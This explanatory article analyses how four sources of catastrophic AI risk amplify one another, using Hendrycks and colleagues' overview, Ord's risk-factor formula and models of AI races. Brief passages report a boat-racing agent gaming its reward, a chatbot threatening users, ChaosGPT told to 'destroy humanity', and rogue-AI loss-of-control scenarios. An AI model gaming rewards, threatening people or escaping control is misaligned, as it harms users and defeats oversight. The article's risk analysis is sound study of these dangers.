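# How the sources of AI risk compound: malicious use, AI races, organizational failure and rogue AI

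## The four risk sources and the claim that they amplify one another

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause, or help cause, harm to very large numbers of people. The gravest kind is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. Researchers usually divide the subject by cause. For instance, terrorists might use an AI system to design a virus, or a company might release a system it cannot control. This division makes the risks easier to study, but one kind of risk may make another more likely or more severe.

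In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) divide the sources of catastrophic AI risk into four and argue that they amplify one another. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research organization that Hendrycks directs. They wrote for a wide audience because earlier work was scattered across papers that were meant for specialists or covered a single danger. They take a risk management approach, asking what could go wrong, and acknowledge that some of the catastrophes they describe are more likely than others and that some rule each other out. Most of the paper discusses the sources one at a time, with hazards, a short fictional story and proposed remedies for each. The argument about amplification takes up about a page near the end.

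### Four sources of risk

- Malicious use, the intentional cause, means people deliberately using AI to do large-scale harm. In a 2022 demonstration, researchers took an AI system that designs non-toxic drug molecules and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, including the known nerve agent VX.
- An AI race, the environmental or structural cause, is competition between companies or states that pushes them to build or deploy AI less safely than they would otherwise choose. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said "A race starts today." Within weeks the company's chatbot had threatened users.
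- Organizational risk, the accidental cause, is the chance of accidents, leaks or bad decisions that arise from the way an AI developer or user works. Researchers at OpenAI were once training a model to write helpful, uplifting replies when they flipped the sign of its reward by mistake during a code cleanup. Overnight the model began to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.
- A rogue AI, the internal cause, is a system that pursues goals its operators did not intend and that they cannot reliably control. The paper's real examples fall well short of catastrophe, though some did harm: a healthcare algorithm that used past costs as a stand-in for need overlooked more than half of the black patients who should have been marked for extra care. In a harmless case from 2016, an OpenAI agent learned to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets, found a spot where it could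 hit the same three over and over, and never finished the race.

Hendrycks and colleagues also call all four sources "proximate" causes, but the word fits the AI race poorly. Competition harms people indirectly, by pushing companies and armies to do things like skip a test or hand a decision to a machine. It mainly makes the other sources worse, and each of the paper's three chains starts with it.

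One source can amplify another by making a catastrophe more likely or more severe, and two effects can also reinforce each other. Hendrycks and colleagues describe scenarios of all three kinds, though they do not classify them this way.

### From a corporate race to malicious use

Suppose a race leads companies to put speed first. One of them cuts spending on information security, and one of its models leaks. More people can then get the model, which makes it more likely that one of them wants to do harm with it. The race has increased organizational risk, which has made malicious use more likely.

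Each step here affects the probability of harm rather than its severity. A leak increases the number of people who might make a deadly pathogen, but it doesn't make the pathogen deadlier. The added risk also lasts, because anyone can copy a leaked model and nobody can recall the copies. If a company neglected security for a few months under pressure from a rival and its model leaked, restoring security afterward would not remove the added chance of misuse.

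Two of the paper's fictional stories show how poor organization can lead to misuse, one through a leak and the other through an ordinary product launch. In the first, a biotechnology startup shares a bioengineering model with approved researchers, the model leaks within weeks, and an extremist group that had lacked the expertise uses it to engineer a virus. In the second, a company's chief risk officer warns that safeguards against misuse are too weak for a more capable model, and a colleague answers that competitors have done much less. The company keeps the same procedures for its later models, and terrorists eventually use one to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems. Poor organization can also cause harm without a race. The startup has no rival in the story, and several of the industrial accidents that Hendrycks and colleagues cite happened where competition was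 weak.

### Capability gains mistaken for safety gains

The next scenario combines an intense race with low organizational safety. It begins when a team believes it is making AI safer but is really making it more capable. An example elsewhere in the paper shows how easily this can happen. Developers commonly fine-tune a model (train it further) to satisfy users' preferences. The model then produces less toxic language, which counts as progress on a common safety metric. But users also prefer smarter assistants, so the same training improves the model's reasoning, planning and coding. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want developers to measure both safety and general capabilities, and to ask whether safety has improved relative to capabilities.

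A team that skips this check speeds up the development of capable models while believing that it has done safety work. That leaves less time to learn how to control them. Faster development also intensifies competition, which further reduces effort on control. Eventually somebody releases a very powerful system and people lose control of it.

This chain raises the probability of a rogue AI through a loop in which the race speeds up development and faster development intensifies the race. The acceleration fades out if each company's advance provokes a slightly smaller response from its rivals, but continues if the response is larger. The danger grows in either case, but by very different amounts, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not estimate how much.

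### Military competition and loss of control

In the military scenario, rivalry between states becomes an arms race in which AI weapons grow more powerful and more autonomous. If armies deploy these weapons without enough control over them, a loss of control becomes deadlier and might even threaten human existence. As written, the scenario makes a loss of control more severe because the AI system has weapons, but not necessarily more likely.

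An earlier part of the paper gives a reason to think that the probability rises too. Military leaders might estimate that more autonomous weapons bring a 10 percent chance of losing control over them, while holding back brings a 99 percent chance of losing a war. Leaders who see the war as a struggle for survival may accept the 10 percent risk. The figures are invented, but the reasoning resembles that of the Cold War, when neither superpower wanted the danger that their arms buildup created.

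*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the same two quantities for a related question, whether conflicts other than wars between great powers make loss of control more dangerous. The quantities are the probability that someone deploys a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) and the harm that follows if someone does. The main hypothesis is that conflict raises the probability, because people deploy poorly controlled systems, or give them risky powers, in conditions where humans struggle to detect and correct errors. This is the most speculative of the paper's three hypotheses, because loss of control has not happened yet and history offers little direct evidence of how conflict affects it.

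### Links outside the three chains

Malicious use appears in the chains only as an outcome, but elsewhere Hendrycks and colleagues also treat it as a cause, because people could create and release rogue AIs on purpose. A month after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, an open-source project turned it into an autonomous agent, ChaosGPT, with instructions that included "destroy humanity." The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but could do little more. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that more capable versions could cause mass damage. They say people might want to release them out of malice, because they believe AI is humanity's rightful successor, or because they believe AI systems deserve freedom.

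They also write that severe malicious use could destabilize society and so make other risks more likely. They give this claim only one sentence, but their discussion of disinformation suggests how it might work. People who cannot agree on facts find it harder to cooperate, including on the dangers of AI. Efforts to prevent misuse could also create risks. Governments that fear terrorists will use AI might expand surveillance and restrict powerful systems to a trusted minority, which could then use them to make its rule permanent.

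Of the four sources, Hendrycks and colleagues single out AI races. They judge that failing to coordinate and stop these races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe, but they give no probability for this or for the alternatives. They base this judgment on a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off. A developer that takes time over safety loses ground to one that does not, so even cautious companies hurry.

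*Against racing to AGI* (2025) contains a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities across the board. Racing means prioritizing reaching AGI first over reducing risk, so it raises several catastrophic risks together. The race is a common cause that weakens several safeguards at once, so the argument doesn't require one kind of trouble to lead to another. This is probably a stronger reason to worry about races than the causal chains, which depend on every step happening.

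### Existing problems and the case against isolation

Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that AI could worsen social problems older than advanced AI until those problems themselves become catastrophes. AI could widen inequalities of power until a global totalitarian regime becomes unshakable. It could spread disinformation until people no longer share an understanding of reality. AI-enabled cyberattacks could make war more likely, and very fast automation could leave people without control of the economy or the skills to run it. This differs from the claim about the four sources, which is that one AI-related danger feeds another.

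*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) develops this idea more fully as the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many lesser disruptions gradually erode a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. No single problem has to be extreme if several weaken society together. This process is hard to quantify, and the paper lists doing so as future work.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from these connections that it makes no practical sense to work on existential risk while ignoring other risks. They argue that tolerating ongoing harms makes them seem normal, and that a society can "drift into danger" this way. They recommend combining broad social and technical measures with ones aimed directly at existential risk, though this recommendation is open to dispute. They also answer the worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. Mass surveillance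 with AI is a problem now and could lead to permanent totalitarianism later, so work on it addresses both present harms and catastrophic risk.

### An argument from scenarios

Hendrycks and colleagues support the claim of amplification with hypothetical examples, introduced with words such as "imagine" and "perhaps." These plausible scenarios show that links between the four sources are possible, which is enough to answer anyone who assumes that the sources are independent. But they don't show how often racing companies cut their security budgets, how much a cut raises the chance of a leak, or how many of the people who obtain a leaked model could do serious harm with it, and the section on connections contains no measurement of any of these. The section also describes only links that make matters worse. A leak might lead a government to regulate, or companies might slow down after an accident,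 and such responses would offset some of the amplification.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use much the same four pathways and agree that they can interact. But they require a separate empirical or theoretical argument for each step between an initial failure and an existential outcome, and they decline to estimate a probability of extinction. The leak scenario falls short of that standard because it ends with a malicious person using the model, well before a catastrophe that nobody can contain or recover from.

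*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and also claims that the categories amplify each other in practice. The idea therefore does not depend on the four-way division, though agreement between overviews is not evidence of how strong any link is.

### The textbook version

Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, published online in 2024 and in print the next year, repeats the three chains word for word and keeps the judgment about races, but it words the passage on existing problems more cautiously. The 2023 paper called an unshakable totalitarian regime and human enfeeblement existential risks. The textbook drops that label for both and adds "perhaps" before the regime.

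In a later chapter, on safety engineering, Hendrycks retells the leak scenario, ending it with the release of a deadly pathogen, and describes the race as an indirect contributor that amplified the risk of malicious use. He warns that such scenarios are simplified, and that real disasters often grow out of many small events with no single root cause. He also adds a driver from outside the four sources, which is war and other turmoil. People who face an urgent threat may neglect AI safety, or may rush to give AI systems more power because the systems help against the threat. AI systems may also behave unpredictably in the unfamiliar conditions of a chaotic environment.

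None of this measures the risk, and the same chapter gives a reason to distrust such a measurement. When rare events are extreme, small errors in their probability can reverse a calculation. Hendrycks gives the example of a bet with a 99.9 percent chance of winning $15 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10,000, which gains about $5 on average. If the chances are 99.7 and 0.3 percent instead, the bet loses about $15 on average. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe to within a fifth of a percentage point, so a precise figure for the total risk would mislead. This objection applies much less to measuring the links between the sources, such as whether companies under competitive pressure spend less on security or test their models for fewer weeks, because these are ordinary events that happen often enough to count.

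## What it means for one risk to amplify another

An AI race does its harm mainly through the other sources of risk, so a list of direct causes would miss much of its influence. The philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to measure this kind of influence in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk.

### Risk factors and security factors

Ord calls anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe a risk factor, and anything that lowers it a security factor. His main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war might not end humanity, but even the threat of one makes states cooperate less and build more weapons. Strong institutions for avoiding existential risk are a security factor, and Ord thinks education and prosperity probably are too. He took the approach from public health, where researchers ask how much illness comes from heart disease and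 how much would disappear if nobody smoked.

To find a factor's contribution, Ord subtracts the risk at the factor's minimum from the risk at its present level. With a vertical bar for "given," this is:

Contribution of F = P(catastrophe | F at its present level) − P(catastrophe | F at its minimum)

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord says that ruling out great-power war for a century would remove about a tenth of all existential risk. He puts the total at one in six, so great-power war contributes about one in sixty, or 1.7 percentage points. He estimates that this is far more than all natural risks combined, including asteroids and supervolcanoes. Both the tenth and the one in six are personal judgments. The contribution also depends on current conditions. Ord later wrote that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had left the nuclear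 situation markedly worse than anyone anticipated when he was writing *The Precipice*, so the figure would presumably be larger now.

A factor that changes other risks only slightly can still matter a lot if those risks are large. Ord puts the chance that humanity loses control of its future to AI this century at 10 percent. A factor that raised this by a tenth, to 11 percent, would add one percentage point to the total risk. He puts the chance of extinction from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000, so making them ten times as dangerous would add less than a tenth of a point.

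### The parts of a risk

Ord's formula measures the size of an effect but does not describe how it comes about. For that, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use an equation from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

Hazard is how severe and common a source of danger is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with it, vulnerability is how easily it damages them, and the ability to cope is how well they can recover. The owners of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, the exposure by building far from towns, and the vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing. The "×" in the equation means that the parts interact, so each can make the others matter more, but it doesn't mean literal multiplication. If people lost control of a powerful AI system, their ability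 to cope might be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika describe the resulting risk as limitless.

One source of AI risk can amplify another by changing any of these terms. A leak gives more people access to a dangerous model, which increases the hazard. A company that skips tests leaves more flaws for attackers to exploit, which increases vulnerability. Misuse that destabilizes a society reduces its ability to cope with later harms.

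Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue for asking how much each factor contributed to a failure, rather than searching for a single root cause. Older methods of accident analysis trace a failure back through a chain of events to the one that started it. This works badly when causes feed back on each other or act together. It also misses conditions that are not events, such as competition, a weak safety culture or an understaffed safety team. For example, operators who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore real ones, and no particular false alarm is to blame.

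The argument is a reason not to infer too much from the three chains in the 2023 overview, since each is a fairly linear sequence from a race to a disaster. Ord's formula avoids the problem because it compares the total risk in two situations, however the factor leads to catastrophe.

### A chain and a common cause

Two invented examples show how much the structure of the links matters. None of the numbers in them is an estimate.

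In the first example, a race raises the chance that a powerful model leaks from 5 percent to 20 percent. Catastrophic misuse has a 10 percent chance of happening after a leak and a 2 percent chance without one, because malicious people have other ways to get help from AI. The total risk of catastrophic misuse is then:

- Without a race: (0.05 × 0.10) + (0.95 × 0.02) = 0.024, or 2.4 percent
- With a race: (0.20 × 0.10) + (0.80 × 0.02) = 0.036, or 3.6 percent

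The race makes a leak four times as likely but catastrophic misuse only 1.5 times as likely, because much of the misuse risk doesn't depend on a leak. If misuse were impossible without a leak, its total probability would rise from 0.5 to 2 percent, which is also a fourfold increase. One risk therefore amplifies another much more when the step connecting them is the only route to harm than when there are other routes.

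Contributions in Ord's sense can't simply be added together. In the same example, with the race under way, ending it would remove 1.2 percentage points of risk, and preventing all leaks would remove 1.6. Doing both would still remove 1.6, because the race adds risk only through leaks.

In the other example, a race acts as a common cause. A developer has three safeguards, perhaps a pre-release test, a monitoring system and a shutdown procedure. Each fails 10 percent of the time, and a catastrophe happens only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, that happens 0.1 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10).

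Now suppose a race is present 20 percent of the time and raises each failure rate to 30 percent, while at other times each rate is 5 percent. Each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time on average. But the chance that all three fail together becomes:

(0.20 × 0.30³) + (0.80 × 0.05³) = 0.0055, or 0.55 percent

Joint failure is now 5.5 times as likely, though no safeguard has become less reliable on average. About 98 percent of the joint failures happen during a race. An inspector who measured each safeguard separately and multiplied the failure rates would miss the increase.

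Safety engineers rely on several layers of protection, a principle called defense in depth, which works less well when the layers share a cause of failure. If safeguards failed independently, adding a fourth of the same kind would cut the chance that they all fail by a factor of ten. With the race, it would cut that chance by a factor of only about 3.4, because the same pressure weakens all four.

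Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that "double catastrophes," in which two disasters strike together, add little risk unless the disasters are correlated. In his example, two independent events that each have a one in 100 chance of happening have only a one in 10,000 chance of coinciding. A race that strains several safeguards at once would make the disasters correlated.

### Loops that settle and loops that run away

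Some links run in a circle. Suppose one company speeds up its development by a month, its rivals respond by speeding up by half a month, and the company then speeds up by another quarter of a month. Each response is half as large as the one before it, so the loop has a gain of 0.5. For a gain g below 1, the total effect as a multiple of the first is:

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 doubles the first effect, so the month becomes two. A gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten and a gain of 0.95 by twenty, so when the gain is near 1, a small error in estimating it changes the estimated total greatly. At a gain of 1, each round adds as much as the last and the total keeps growing, and above 1, each round adds more than the last.

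A response can also reduce the first effect. Suppose an advance alarms regulators and they undo half of it, then half of that correction is reversed, and so on. The gain is −0.5, and the total effect is two-thirds of the first.

No real feedback loop can grow forever. Sienicki and Sienicki consider AI systems that help researchers build better AI systems, which then help them more. They argue that this feedback need not lead to runaway growth, since computing power, energy, data and slow human decisions may all limit it. The same help could also speed up work on evaluation and defense. But a loop that eventually stops can still do great harm first if it moves faster than the people trying to keep it safe.

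### Whether the four sources are parallel

Hendrycks and colleagues list the four sources side by side, but races and badly run organizations look more like what Ord calls risk factors, which make a catastrophe more likely, while malicious use and rogue AI can cause one directly. If so, it is nearly true by definition that a race amplifies the other sources.

Other researchers do separate the two kinds. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats race dynamics, accidents and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers," apart from its main categories of risk. Indifference here means that a company knows about a danger and goes ahead anyway, as Ford did with the Pinto's fuel tank. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four core risks: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the lock-in of a harmful regime or set of values. It lists racing separately as a factor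 that makes these risks worse, along with proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to many people and states.

This criticism of the list is fair, but it weakens the claim about amplification less. Ord designed his formula to compare risks and risk factors on the same scale, and one thing can be both. A company might cause a disaster by accident, without any malicious person or rogue system. Criminals who steal a model misuse someone else's work, and they also add to the number of groups able to develop advanced AI. Barnett and Scher argue that such proliferation makes a coordinated pause harder and so raises the risk of losing control.

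Because several sources can contribute to the same catastrophe, their risks can't be added up as if they were separate parts of a total. If a race leads to a leak and a terrorist uses the leaked model, the resulting catastrophe belongs under AI races, organizational failure and malicious use, so adding the three would count it three times. Some links between the sources also need more evidence than others. Few people doubt that intense competition can make accidents more likely, but it is much less obvious that misuse makes competition more intense.

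### Interactions without reliable numbers

Nobody has reliable figures for how strongly the sources interact. Sienicki and Sienicki give an equation for scoring each route to catastrophe. It adds up the relevant factors and the products of pairs of factors, which represent interactions, then uses an S-shaped curve to turn the sum into a score between 0 and 1. They say that neither the equation's form nor its coefficients are calibrated. A positive coefficient on a pair of factors does not always mean that the two amplify each other, because a score already close to 1 has little room to rise.

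They also object to multiplying all the factors together, because a zero for any one factor would make the whole risk zero. But an AI system with no autonomy can still help a terrorist. This objection would apply to Hendrycks and Mazeika if they meant their "×" literally, but they don't.

Rough models can still help show which conclusions depend on exact numbers. Suppose that in the leak example the chance of catastrophic misuse after a leak is 4 percent instead of 10. The race then raises the total risk from 2.1 to 2.4 percent, an increase one quarter as large as before. The size of the increase depends on the numbers chosen, but the race adds risk as long as races make leaks more likely, leaks make misuse more likely, and nothing else offsets these effects.

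Great-power war is one of the few risk factors for which someone has tried to quantify separate pathways. *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) estimates a 1 to 2 percent chance of an existential disaster from such a war before 2100. It covers wars that destroy civilization and wars that leave it too weak to survive a later disaster. It leaves out the effect of international tension on other risks when no war breaks out, because the size of that effect was too uncertain to model. Ord's figure of 1.7 percentage points includes this effect, so the two estimates measure different things even though the numbers are close. The omitted effect is the one that most resembles what an AI race is supposed to do.

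Even the direction of this effect is uncertain. Tension makes cooperation harder and speeds up the development of weapons, but poppinfresh points out that it may also speed up the development of defenses. Rival countries may also adopt more varied policies, so they don't all make the same mistake. This is a reason to be careful with claims about amplification in general, because a pressure that seems to increase a risk may also reduce it in other ways.

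### Remedies that work against each other

If the sources of risk are connected, a remedy for one can worsen another. Restricting access to powerful models can concentrate power, and slowing development can let a less careful rival take the lead.

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), lists the use of AI by terrorists separately from its use by a dictator or a company to seize power. He expects that some government action will be necessary, but warns that regulations often backfire, especially when technology is changing fast. He wants rules to be simple and to impose as little burden as possible. As chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in how governments regulate AI.

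Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, countries jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In the third, governments mostly leave companies alone. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher's ratings of these responses are based on their own judgment.

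| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The national project shows the trade-off most clearly. Central control would keep powerful models from spreading, so misuse gets a low rating. But the project is itself a race, and success would leave one government with enormous power. Barnett and Scher favor the international halt and rate it best, though they acknowledge that it would be hard to achieve and that a government could use the machinery for authoritarian ends.

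The sabotage scenario resembles a proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of the data company Scale AI). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would hold back from seeking a decisive lead in AI because they would expect their rivals to sabotage the project.

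Barnett and Scher point out that such a deterrent requires security at the leading AI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere. States must also be able to detect and stop a dangerous project before it can produce a decisive advantage. Better security ordinarily helps prevent misuse, but here too much of it could undermine the deterrent.

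Trade-offs like these are also connections between the sources. Reducing one risk can increase another, so a remedy has to be judged by its effect on the total risk. Some measures reduce several risks at once. Outside the sabotage scenario, better protection against theft keeps models from terrorists and keeps new competitors from joining the race with stolen technology.

### Targeted or broad work

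People who accept that the sources amplify each other still disagree about what to do. Some favor work on a particular danger, such as technical research on controlling AI systems. Others favor broad interventions, such as regulation or a better safety culture, which might reduce many dangers a little.

Ord, who introduced the term risk factor, told Wiblin and colleagues that without the concept people may focus too narrowly on separate risks, but that it may also lead them to work on generic good causes. Almost anything worthwhile, such as better education, can be seen as a security factor. The factor's effect may be small, or so many things may influence the factor that one person's effort makes little difference. Millions of people already work on education, while very few work on the risks Ord considers largest, so he expects an extra person to achieve more by working on a specific, neglected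 risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika put more weight on work that improves general conditions. They think it is simplistic to demand that every project show a direct effect on a particular failure, because many accidents arise from those conditions. For example, research that makes safety features cheaper doesn't prevent any particular accident, but it makes later designers more likely to include them. They also quote the view that safety culture is the most important thing to fix to prevent future accidents. They still see a role for technical work. In their scheme, alignment research reduces the hazard from AI systems, and robustness research reduces vulnerability.

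The invented example of the three safeguards suggests that the structure of the risks alone can't settle whether technical work or efforts to limit races would reduce risk more. If technical researchers halve one safeguard's failure rate, both during a race and at other times, the chance that all three fail falls from 0.55 percent to about 0.28 percent. It falls to about the same level if diplomats or regulators instead halve the share of time that a race is present, from 20 to 10 percent.

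So the choice depends largely on which is easier to halve. Ord's argument about neglected work favors the safeguard, since a small team can improve a monitoring system, while ending a race requires agreement among most of the competitors. But less racing would also mean fewer leaks, which better monitoring might not achieve. When estimates are this uncertain, *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on Ord's book, suggests instead spreading resources across several kinds of work and putting more into resilience.

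## Models, experiments and simulations of the links

The three chains in the 2023 overview rely most on the claim that competition makes people less careful. Economists and game theorists have modeled this claim in detail, and researchers have more recently studied it with human players and AI systems. Researchers have studied the other links much less.

### When a risk of extinction looks worth taking

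In the example from Hendrycks and colleagues, a military leader can race and accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction to avoid a 99 percent chance of losing a war. If extinction has a badness of 1, defeat has a badness of d, and racing removes all risk of defeat, then racing has an expected badness of 0.10 and holding back has an expected badness of 0.99d. Racing is therefore rational only if d is more than about 0.101, which means the leader must think defeat is at least about a tenth as bad as extinction. Someone who valued the lives of people in every country equally would probably set d much lower.

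The case weakens if both sides race and either may still lose. Suppose each side's weapons have a separate 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and each side has an even chance of defeat if humanity survives. The chance of extinction is now 19 percent. For a leader whose rival is already racing, the expected costs are:

- Race too: 0.19 + (0.81 × 0.50)d = 0.19 + 0.405d
- Hold back: 0.10 + (0.90 × 0.99)d = 0.10 + 0.891d

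Racing is now the better choice only if defeat is at least 0.185 times as bad as extinction, nearly double the earlier threshold.

If neither side raced and each had an even chance of defeat, the expected loss would be 0.5d. Both sides are better off this way unless they think defeat is more than twice as bad as extinction. But if one side holds back, the other can still remove its own risk of defeat by racing, with an expected loss of 0.10, and will prefer to do so if d is above 0.2. So for any d between 0.2 and 2, each leader does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if neither had raced. These numbers are invented, like the original ones, but they show that the argument holds even if the leaders aren't reckless.

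### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

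A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. μ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the difference in skill between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

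Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives:

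s = μ / (en), up to a maximum of 1

With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. The chance of disaster is therefore 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. The formulas for all three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
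|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger, as one would expect. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team, so a close race is dangerous.

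Even in this model, more competitors can make a race safer. Suppose skill matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams cut their precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model assumes that a team can get ahead by being less safe, so it can't show that competition makes developers careless. It shows which conditions would make that trade-off more dangerous. The teams choose only once, so they can't respond to what their rivals do.

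### Later models with different answers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead matters. A state that leads by half a point has a 73 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 2 and 99 percent when it is 10.

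States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. They also recall that the American atomic bomb project went ahead partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

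The effect of falling behind also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize related work in which a wider gap between rivals raises the risk when hostility is high and lowers it when hostility is low.

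In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

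Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same number of companies. When there are few competitors, extra resources can make development safer because companies can spend on both speed and safety. A company can also reduce risk by convincingly committing to move slowly, since its rivals should then slow down as well.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies adjust their speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, where 1 is the companies' top speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What happens depends on the disaster rate that the companies face if they race:

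- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two companies that start level with safety research can't keep to a safe pace.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1.0. The disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them, so the outcome depends on what the companies expect each other to do. If the leading company slows down and its rival also slows down after catching up, both are better off. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5 percent less value than it would have had from racing.

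Greater danger to the companies themselves gives them more reason to hold back, so this link dampens the risk. But they must be able to see what their rivals are doing. A company that can hide its new models for a while can build a lead before anyone responds, which makes a safe pace harder to maintain. Openness helps here, whereas knowledge increased the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. This is probably because companies that can watch and respond can punish a rival for speeding up, which is impossible when everyone chooses only once.

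*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons for racing: impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. A remedy for one may do little about the others. For example, making a company pay for the harm it causes would not make it more patient.

### People in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. Races lasted nine rounds on average, but players didn't know when theirs would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points,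 and tied players split them.

A winner could then lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner in the 90 percent group who had chosen Unsafe in two-thirds of the rounds had a 60 percent chance of losing everything.

The analysis of 338 people supported neither of the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. People in the 90 percent group chose Unsafe about as often as those in the 60 percent group, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices. A strict evolutionary model of the same game, in which successful strategies spread, predicts a much larger difference, with Unsafe choices falling from 98 to 2 percent between the two groups. The model fits better when it includes much more random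 behavior.

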